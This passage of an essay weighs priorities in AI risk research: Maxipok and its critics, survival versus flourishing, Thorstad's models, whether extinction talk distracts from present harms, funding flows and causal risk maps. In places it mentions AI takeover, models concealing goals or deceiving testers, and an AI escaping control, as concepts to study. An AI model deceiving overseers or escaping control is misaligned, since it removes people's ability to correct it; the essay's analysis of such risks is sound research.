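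They argue that uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because combining a two-cluster forecast with a spread-out one gives some probability to outcomes between the clusters. The possibility that Dichotomy is true could still dominate the calculation if the stakes are far higher in that case. But the same reasoning favours a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than other things over one on which it is a thousand times better, and a theory on which it is ten billion times better over both, with no obvious place to stop.

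### Whether everything else washes out

Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if only a catastrophe had lasting effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over millions of years.

That would support a different rule, as MacAskill and Assadi point out. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems that killed everyone and survived on their own would be such a civilisation, so preventing an AI takeover would lose its priority. Few people who cite Maxipok in support of AI safety would welcome that conclusion.

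They also doubt that all effects fade over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. The distances between stars might let groups that settle other star systems hold them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last. Short-lived events can influence either process. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive in that time.

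MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their judgement depends on technology that nobody has built and that could fail in ordinary ways. For example, an AI system enforcing a constitution would keep learning about the world and might come to interpret the same words differently. But the claim that the effects of everything short of extinction fade is just as speculative, and Maxipok's defenders would need it to be true in almost every case.

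Some defenders think these objections miss the point, because Maxipok is a heuristic and one counterexample can't refute a heuristic. Bostrom called it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". MacAskill and Assadi argue against the more exact claim that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. A person could doubt that claim and still find Maxipok the most useful rule available. It may also be easier to agree on, since rival governments might all promise not to end the world even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

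The objection is fair. The world-government case shows that Maxipok can go wrong, but not how often, and a planner needs to know what to use instead. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, proposes working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. That widens the list of priorities to include the rights of digital minds and the design of global institutions. The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can measure a change that small in the future's expected value, though estimating changes in existential risk is not much easier.

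### Surviving and flourishing

In a related series of essays, MacAskill argues that poor futures are a bigger problem than early catastrophe. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid extinction, permanent disempowerment, or any other outcome that leaves the future with roughly zero value. Flourishing is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

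In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future if it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best possible. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving that future from 10 per cent of the best to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of not surviving.

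The ratio varies a great deal with the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, includes these cases:

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
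| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Promoting flourishing matters more than preventing extinction whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share of the best feasible future's value that survivors can expect to achieve. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 95 per cent likely, but that survivors would do fairly well, would put preventing extinction first. The share of value is also much harder to estimate than the chance of survival. A future could be wonderful by present standards and still score 10 per cent if the best feasible future is ten times better, so the estimate depends heavily on how good one thinks the best feasible future is.

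MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds that need saving from catastrophe may have less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The average of the two futures is 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world is 95 per cent likely to be the badly run one. The future they saved is then worth only about 1.9 per cent on average, so saving it does about a fifth as much good as it first seemed.

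These figures compare solving one problem completely with solving the other completely, and nobody can do either. To decide where the next million pounds should go, a funder needs to know how much a little more work would reduce each problem, because money does more good on a small problem that people can influence than on a huge one that nobody can.

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge this, and say that if their case fails, this is probably why. A company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research alone, but rules for dividing up space or giving rights to digital minds need many governments to agree. Some people would have selfish reasons to oppose them. Early work may also be wasted if AGI arrives before it produces results, or if later AI systems can do it better. But work on AI takeover also looked close to hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do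 it.

They guess that flourishing is a problem on the order of 100 times larger than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Since they think the last two roughly cancel, the guesses taken literally imply that work on flourishing is about 100 times as valuable. They conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, which suggests that they don't rely very heavily on the guesses.

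Some readers questioned these inputs when MacAskill (2025) presented the argument on an online forum in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* Ben West pointed out that plans for a better future can easily backfire. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but they could outnumber people so heavily that humanity would immediately lose control. Preventing extinction seemed to West to be one of the most reliable things anyone could do. MacAskill had also argued that survival will attract more effort as the dangers become obvious, because people badly want to live. Rohin Shah replied that the world routinely fails at anything that takes a little foresight. If Shah is right, survival could stay neglected even though nearly everybody wants it.

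### Doubts about astronomical value

So far both sides have assumed that the future is probably vast. David Thorstad thinks longtermists have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk, even on their own moral assumptions. One calculation he disputes is a later one by Bostrom, which supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. About 10¹⁶ lives would then lie ahead, and cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

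Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this makes an enormous task look tiny, because the risk is the total over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little influence over the risk in later centuries.

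The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Thorstad reworks a published cost estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1 per cent. In its most favourable version, the original estimate was between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. If humanity faces a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, many of the lives saved from a pandemic are lost to another catastrophe, and the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

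The third concerns population. Longtermists often assume that humanity will grow to fill the space available, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. In one projection that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if the trend continues, even with no risk of extinction. That is far below 10¹⁶, although long-range demographic projections are unreliable and this one doesn't account for digital minds.

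Thorstad develops the point about background risk in *High risk, low reward*. In its simplest model, each century is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is

*v(1 − r)/r*

At a risk of 20 per cent this comes to four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1 per cent to nearly a thousand. Suppose somebody removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, it falls by two percentage points, and the present and future together are worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2 per cent, it falls by 0.2 points, and the present and future are worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. A higher risk makes the effort more likely to prevent extinction but leaves a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, then, a higher risk doesn't make prevention more valuable, though people who think the danger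 is very high have usually taken it to do so.

The usual answer is that the danger is temporary. If risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, it is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

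Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall, since the technology that raised the risk will keep getting more powerful. But the paper sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under one system able to manage the other risks. Many people who work on AI safety expect something like this, so for them the main question is still open. The models also treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't cover permanent disempowerment.

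Thorstad's arguments also do not favour trajectory impact in general, because a short future leaves less time for improvements to last. With a constant 20 per cent risk, making every future century 5 per cent better is worth 0.05 × 4*v*, or 0.2*v*. That is twice the gain from removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk. But neither gain is astronomical, and ordinary work on health or poverty could compete with both.

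*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) challenges another assumption, that the population would recover after a catastrophe that left some survivors. In standard population models, it may not. The philosopher Derek Parfit took recovery for granted when he argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction rules out all later generations.

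If a nuclear war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its factories, farms and other capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and people's reasons for having children would stay the same. The population could grow again, but every later generation would be half the size it would otherwise have been. The war would therefore prevent half of all future lives. Recovery would be more likely if scarce natural resources had been limiting the population, because each survivor would then have more resources and raise a larger family. Few economists think resource scarcity determines modern birth rates, though it could do so again.

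Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing extinction competes with other priorities, including preventing survivable global catastrophes, but not that it is a waste of money. The two kinds of work also overlap. Preparing for pandemics, for example, lowers the chance of both a catastrophic pandemic that humanity would survive and one that would cause extinction.

### Where disempowerment and equity come in

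Under Maxipok, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as reducing the risk of permanent disempowerment by one point. If people keep some control over AI systems but permanently lose a fifth of the future's value, this partial disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe, and the loss appears only in the trajectory term. A planner who followed Maxipok strictly would have reason to study partial disempowerment only as a possible cause of existential catastrophe.

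The formula values every future after a catastrophe at zero, which leaves out any differences between them. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing AI systems' values so that a system that escaped control would still produce a good future. By the Global Priorities Institute's test, such a takeover might not be a catastrophe.

Longtermists already seem to be paying more attention to such outcomes. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests this may be because alignment looks more promising, AI is advancing quickly and American government has become more worrying. Hutchinson had seen little discussion of the shift that mentioned the very long run, and thought the shift might have partly social causes. It is therefore weak evidence that the arguments against Maxipok have persuaded anyone.

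The importance of equity depends greatly on how long unfair arrangements last. In a future of a thousand equally valuable centuries, an injustice that makes one century 20 per cent worse removes 0.02 per cent of the total value, which is too little to count as a grand challenge. An injustice that makes every century just 1 per cent worse removes 1 per cent of the total, fifty times as much. Rules that permanently gave a few companies or countries control over AI, or over resources in space, could cause this lasting kind of harm. The harm from a hiring program that marks people down for their surnames is probably temporary, because employers can replace the program.

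Thorstad's simple model reverses this ranking. With a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the expected loss from the permanent injustice is 0.04*v*, while the loss from the temporary one, if it happens this century, is 0.16*v*, four times as much. So to set present unfairness aside on these grounds, a planner needs to believe that the future will probably be long, not just that it could be.

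Temporary unfairness can also become permanent. If only a few people have a say in AI policy when governments write lasting rules, those few will shape the rules, even if everyone else gets a vote ten years later. Longtermists therefore have a reason to care about who takes part in decisions now, but much less reason to care about electricity bills near a data centre, unless the bills change who has political power.

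All of this concerns the impartial good, but people have other obligations too. MacAskill says that long-term value is only one part of ethics and that special duties to people alive now also matter. A company that builds an unfair system owes something to the people it harms, however small their loss may seem compared with the whole future. A government institute is accountable to its citizens, which is a reason to study harms to them that would not be a priority in any calculation about the distant future.

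## Whether a wide scope helps or hinders the work

A planner who thinks all four outcomes matter might still study only one, usually extinction, because a narrow programme could be easier to run and more likely to produce something useful.

### Concreteness and agreement

Critch and Krueger give two practical reasons for concentrating on extinction instead of global catastrophes in general. It is relatively concrete, and nearly everyone agrees that avoiding it is important. They think computer scientists have more focused discussions when they share an outcome like that. Human disempowerment is harder to pin down, because economists could disagree about whether people have lost meaningful influence over the economy.

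Extinction is a concrete outcome, but researchers spend most of their time on causes, which can be harder to define. A team that wants to prevent extinction studies questions such as whether a model conceals its goals, and concealment is about as hard to define as influence. Limiting the agenda to extinction can also split a single line of research. Some people who fear an AI takeover think it might leave many humans alive. A team that studied only takeovers that kill everyone would have to guess whether anyone would survive before it knew whether a project was in scope.

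The agreement is about how bad extinction would be, and the public dispute is mostly about how likely it is. Surveys suggest that people agree more readily about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 4,800 Americans thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if everyone regards extinction as far worse. A ten-point scale may explain some of this, since a person who gives job losses an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

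Concreteness and agreement are useful in a technical workshop or a negotiation between rival governments, but they are weaker reasons for choosing what a whole institute studies.

### Depth, measurable results and political opposition

A team of six that covers takeovers, engineered viruses, labour markets and biased hiring has only one or two people on each subject, and they can hardly check one another's work. Money does not remove this problem. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, the head of that work names staff time as the main limit on its impact. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, 43 of the 119 people who work on Coefficient's grants belong to teams focused on AI. With over $1 billion to commit this year, each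 of the 43 has roughly $23 million to handle, so any new subject takes time from their existing work.

However, a team that studies only extinction can still be spread too thin, because research on AI-designed viruses needs biologists and research on takeovers needs computer scientists. Another team might study only how AI concentrates power, which would cover parts of both disempowerment and equity in depth. The need for depth is a good reason for a small team to ask few questions, but it doesn't determine which outcomes those questions should address.

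Success seems harder to judge when the single target is preventing extinction, although supporters of a narrow scope also say that a single target makes it easier. Humanity's survival to 2040 would be almost no evidence that a particular programme helped, because people might have survived anyway. Researchers can check progress on present harms directly. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A team could change the model and run the same cases again. Teams working on extinction can measure intermediate outcomes, such as how often a model deceives a tester, but so can teams working on anything else. Coefficient reports its growth largely in dollars committed, which it describes as a proxy for the good opportunities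 it is finding.

The worry about partisan opposition is better founded. Work on bias attracts political enemies, as the British institute's change of remit suggests, and a programme that depends on one government's money could lose it over a strand on fairness. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, describes an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants people to reject the imposition of "niche morality" on AI and build it as fast as they can. But dropping fairness would have spared a programme only some of Andreessen's criticism, because he was just as critical of people who fear extinction. He called their position non-scientific and warned that the regulation they want could create a cartel of AI companies protected from competition.

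A funder can manage the problem by making separate decisions for each goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose grants aim to reduce existential risk, runs separate tracks for freedom and fairness alongside its main one. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman among the 2025 fairness evaluators. For 2026, the fund planned $10–20 million for the main track and $2–4 million for each of the others. Manifund reports that the fund's evaluators recommended $13.5 million in the main track, $8.0 million for fairness and $31.2 million for freedom. Some evaluators objected to how the round was run, though there is no evidence that the number of tracks caused the problems. The arrangement did at least get money to fairness work from donors whose main concern is survival.

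### Allies, early evidence and hedging

A wide programme may win support from people who would never join a campaign about extinction. Some campaigners already take this approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for online creators, part of a drive by people in AI safety to persuade the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. The fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society, and videos about either workplace automation or catastrophe counted towards that share.

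People who disagree about the danger can also form alliances. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A group of members of the European Parliament doubted the letter's warnings about existential risk but wrote their own letter, which may have sped up the EU's AI Act.

Some people who work on the present harms of AI do not want this alliance. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who do such work. Suspicion is reasonable when an institute mentions labour or fairness in its publicity but does not fund research on them. An institute that hires labour economists and publishes their findings has a better claim to be an ally, so this argument supports a wide scope only if the institute does the research.

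Present harms provide evidence sooner than future catastrophes do. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars, which endanger individual lives but not humanity. A safety technique that works on cars would reduce existential risk if it also generalised to much more powerful systems, but could create "a false sense of security" if it didn't. A wide programme therefore gets this benefit only if someone on it studies which techniques generalise.

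Labour research offers more specific early evidence. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems will need people for as long as people run the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping that keep computers going. They expect each large step towards automating these industries to be visible and to give people time to intervene. If they are right, an economist tracking automation for its effect on wages would also be tracking a warning sign of extinction. Some routes to extinction would give no such warning. For example, a person who used AI to design a lethal virus would not need an automated economy first.

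Another reason for breadth is that researchers may be wrong about which danger is real. Suppose that a programme has ten researchers, that either sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment is the serious threat, and that five people working on a problem would find 70 per cent of what ten would. If the programme splits its staff evenly, it gets 70 per cent of the useful results whichever threat is real. If it puts everyone on takeover, it gets all of them or none, so concentrating is better only if the researchers are more than 70 per cent sure that takeover is the real threat. These figures are invented. If five people would find only 40 per cent of what ten would, the programme would do better to pick one threat, even with no idea which is real.

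Hedging therefore suits large programmes better than small ones. A field can also hedge if each institute focuses on one danger, as long as they do not all choose the same one.

Another advantage of wide programmes is that their work on present harms stays useful if powerful AI takes decades to arrive. Repairing a biased hiring program helps this year's applicants whenever powerful AI comes. The advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because much research on catastrophe stays useful too. Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but still thinks most of the work would be worth doing under long timelines. If timelines are short, slow work on institutions could come too late, whether or not it concerns fairness.

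### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics go further and say that attention to extinction actively harms work on everything else. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Meyer reported from a speech in Berlin that she thought the neglected harms included bias, disinformation and mass surveillance. In the *Transcript* of a Futurist Summit discussion, Whittaker also describes a campaign, funded by large technology companies, to displace concern about social harms with "religious sci-fi fantasies". Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, said in June 2023 that the science-fiction narrative "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Jecker and colleagues write that existential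 risk is "readily amplified and assigned disproportionate weight, diverting attention from immediate threats".

Some of these critics would let research on extinction continue. Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside present harms, AI's benefits and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They think talk of AI extinction crowds out discussion of all these other topics. Richards and colleagues also support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority.

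Richards and colleagues explain in unusual detail how a focus on extinction would distract from AI's present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can consider only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also focus on what others focus on, so a whole society can end up looking at one thing. They conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily" takes attention and money from AI's present harms.

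If time and money are limited, attention to one AI risk has to displace something, but that could be transport policy or tax reform rather than another AI risk. Interest in one danger of a technology might even make people more interested in its other dangers. Whether one risk distracts from others is an empirical question, to be answered separately for what the public worries about, what legislators do, and where money and staff go.

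The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not much in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

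The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted *P* value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
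| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

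If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, its effects on their concern about those harms should be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception, which runs against the paper's title, came from the second experiment, where participants who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Together, the experiments are evidence against a large distraction effect on what people worry about, but they could have missed a small one.

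The experiments also tested the effect of five headlines, which is very different from months of news. Participants could rate one danger higher without rating another lower, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide among them. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

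A much smaller survey, run as a student project with 82 respondents, addressed resources a little more directly by asking about support for policies and research funding. People who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias. The correlation was 0.28, though with so few respondents the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Respondents who answered questions about safety first showed no less concern about bias afterwards, and more support for policies against it. However, respondents could say that both kinds of research deserve funding without having to give anything up.

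### What legislators did

The risk of human extinction from AI became prominent news in spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive", although she had warned the same month that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, though introducing a bill takes much less time than passing one.

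The international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the year's most prominent meeting on AI, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied, perhaps rightly, that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

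*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation and disinformation. The paper argues that neither the focus on existential risk nor the focus on these present harms properly captures harms in the global South, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before large language models. A research programme could therefore study both extinction and present harms and still miss the people bearing many of those harms.

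Bias can also be dropped from a research agenda for reasons other than concern about extinction. When ministers removed bias from the British institute's remit in 2025, they did not mention extinction.

Search data from 2022 and 2023 are similarly mixed. One analyst modelled how Google searches for existential risk affected searches for other AI topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The analyst, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, acknowledged that the model probably left out other influences.

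### Where the money goes

Growth in funding for AI safety over the past few years has weakened one argument for a narrow scope. Supporters of a narrow scope often say that a programme on extinction fills a gap because other funders already pay for work on fairness. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figures for 13 funders of AI safety add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. The 2026 figure also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

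The largest commitment on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years so that people have a stake in the future of AI. That averages $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what Manifund expects safety funders to give in 2026. Humanity AI's first pooled grants totaled just over $18 million, including $10 million set aside for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that another group, including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group, will spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help people in precarious situations. Those tools could spread AI's benefits more fairly, but building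 them is not research on AI's harms.

These figures probably overstate the gap. Manifund tries to list every large safety funder, while the figures for fairness come from two announcements and leave out separate grants by individual foundations. Some of the safety money also goes to problems other than extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, and a new German fund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, supports work on power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development. Even so, a planner can no longer assume that extinction is neglected and fairness is well funded.

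Government spending could change this comparison, but Manifund mentions it only in passing. The British institute's Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million from public, philanthropic and company sources. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on AI interpretability, control and robustness. These figures are of limited use without a comparable figure for publicly funded research on fairness.

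So far there is little sign that money for work on extinction risk came out of budgets for fairness. The two kinds of work have mostly different donors. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, while Humanity AI draws on foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which were already supporting AI ethics groups. In November 2023, late in the year when extinction first dominated the news, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody can know whether fairness would have received still more if extinction had stayed out of the news.

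Public attention is also a poor guide to spending. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. But Coefficient had doubled its spending on AI safety in 2025 and was on track to more than double it again. Experiments on what the public worries about therefore provide little evidence about funding, whatever their results.

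The surge of attention after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is too recent to settle the question. Funders had already committed much of that year's safety money, including $352 million from Coefficient in August. After the resignation, the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund on 14 September, and in October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Neither commitment is known to have been a response to Coxon or to have replaced a gift to work on fairness. A proper test would need at least a year of records to compare grants, hiring and legislative hearings on bias before and after September 2026.

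Safety and fairness work may compete most directly in hiring. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to attract talented people, and someone who can test a model for deception can often test it for discrimination too. If safety groups can pay much more, they may draw these people away from fairness work even while both budgets grow. None of the studies of distraction counted staff.

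A new institute of six people has good reason to choose only a few questions, because it needs to study them in depth, but it has little practical reason to choose only questions about extinction. A large funder has much less reason to keep a narrow scope, because it can pay for several specialised teams and hedge between them.

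## Tracing how one harm leads to another

Researchers concerned only with extinction may still have good reason to study disempowerment or unfairness, because either could make extinction more likely. A causal map can show such claims, with a box for each event or condition and an arrow wherever one raises or lowers the chance of another.

### Drawing the map

A simple map of the four outcomes might begin with AI replacing workers. Arrows would show how each harm leads to the next. Citizens lose political influence because their strikes no longer hurt anyone. Governments then have less reason to listen to voters, so safety rules weaken, making it easier for somebody to use AI to make a lethal virus. The resulting pandemic is a global catastrophe, and also extinction if nobody survives. Unfairness could make the pandemic worse. If a health service's software often misdiagnoses one group of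 patients, that group may stop trusting the service and refuse its vaccines. Another arrow runs from the pandemic back to lost political influence, since a government could take emergency powers and never give them up.

Each of these arrows is a guess until there is evidence for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) would call the route from automation to the pandemic a risk scenario, but it also requires a scenario to include the events that might interrupt it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a similar requirement for every arrow. Proving that AI replaces workers does not prove that those workers lose political influence. Blocking one arrow prevents only the disasters that depend on it.

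*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows from the nuclear and aerospace industries, traces harms forward from the features of an AI system and backward from the damage to its possible causes. Doing both helps because the first can reveal consequences nobody was looking for and the second, causes that have little to do with AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) suggests also asking who makes each decision, where their incentives conflict, and which feedback loops amplify or dampen the harm.

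Engineers can quantify such a map in several ways. A fault tree, like the one Baum and Barrett drew for an AI takeover, starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. An event tree starts from one incident and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds or fails. A Bayesian network gives every box a probability that depends on the boxes with arrows into it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe where these methods struggle. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so it cannot show lost influence leading to bad laws that reduce influence further. Modelers can get round this by drawing a separate box for each date, so that influence in 2030 affects the laws of 2031, which affect influence in 2032. But the network soon becomes unmanageable. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no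 causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Most current models avoid the problem by treating their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Ten factors form 45 pairs, any of which might be correlated.

They still think a model is worth building before anyone has numbers for it, because building it exposes assumptions and shows which steps an attacker would find hardest. Their work covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, but not job losses or biased algorithms, so researchers who want a programme that connects equity to catastrophe will have to adapt these methods.

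### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose most of their influence over governments and economies. Catastrophe, here, means a later event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its probability is 15 per cent if people have lost their influence and 5 per cent if they have not. The overall probability of catastrophe is

*P(C) = (0.2 × 0.15) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.07*

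If a research programme halves the chance of disempowerment, this becomes

*P(C) = (0.1 × 0.15) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06*

The full set of outcomes shows what else has changed:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment without catastrophe | 17% | 8.5% |
| Disempowerment and catastrophe | 3% | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe without disempowerment | 4% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 76% | 85.5% |

If we count only catastrophes, the programme lowers the risk by one percentage point. This leaves out the 8.5-point fall in the chance that people lose their influence without a catastrophe following. How much that fall matters depends on how bad disempowerment is in itself. A permanent but only moderate loss, for instance, would be part of what MacAskill and Assadi call trajectory impact.

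The one-point gain is the ten-point fall in disempowerment multiplied by the ten-point gap between the chance of catastrophe with disempowerment (15 per cent) and without it (5 per cent). This holds only if disempowerment causes the gap. A reckless race between AI companies might make both disempowerment and catastrophe more likely, without either causing the other. If the race explains the whole gap, a programme that restores people's influence but does not slow the race leaves the chance of catastrophe at 7 per cent. If the race explains half the gap, the programme lowers that chance by half a point.

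Someone who cares only about extinction must also estimate how often these catastrophes kill everyone. If one in ten does, halving the chance of disempowerment lowers the chance of extinction from 0.7 to 0.6 per cent, a cut of a seventh that might be hard to match by working on extinction directly. But if a programme on fairness lowers the chance of disempowerment by one percentage point instead of ten, the chance of extinction falls by only a hundredth of a point. Each additional link usually weakens the effect, so researchers concerned only with extinction have less reason to study harms far back in the chain, unless those harms feed into many chains at once.

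### Decisive and accumulative risk

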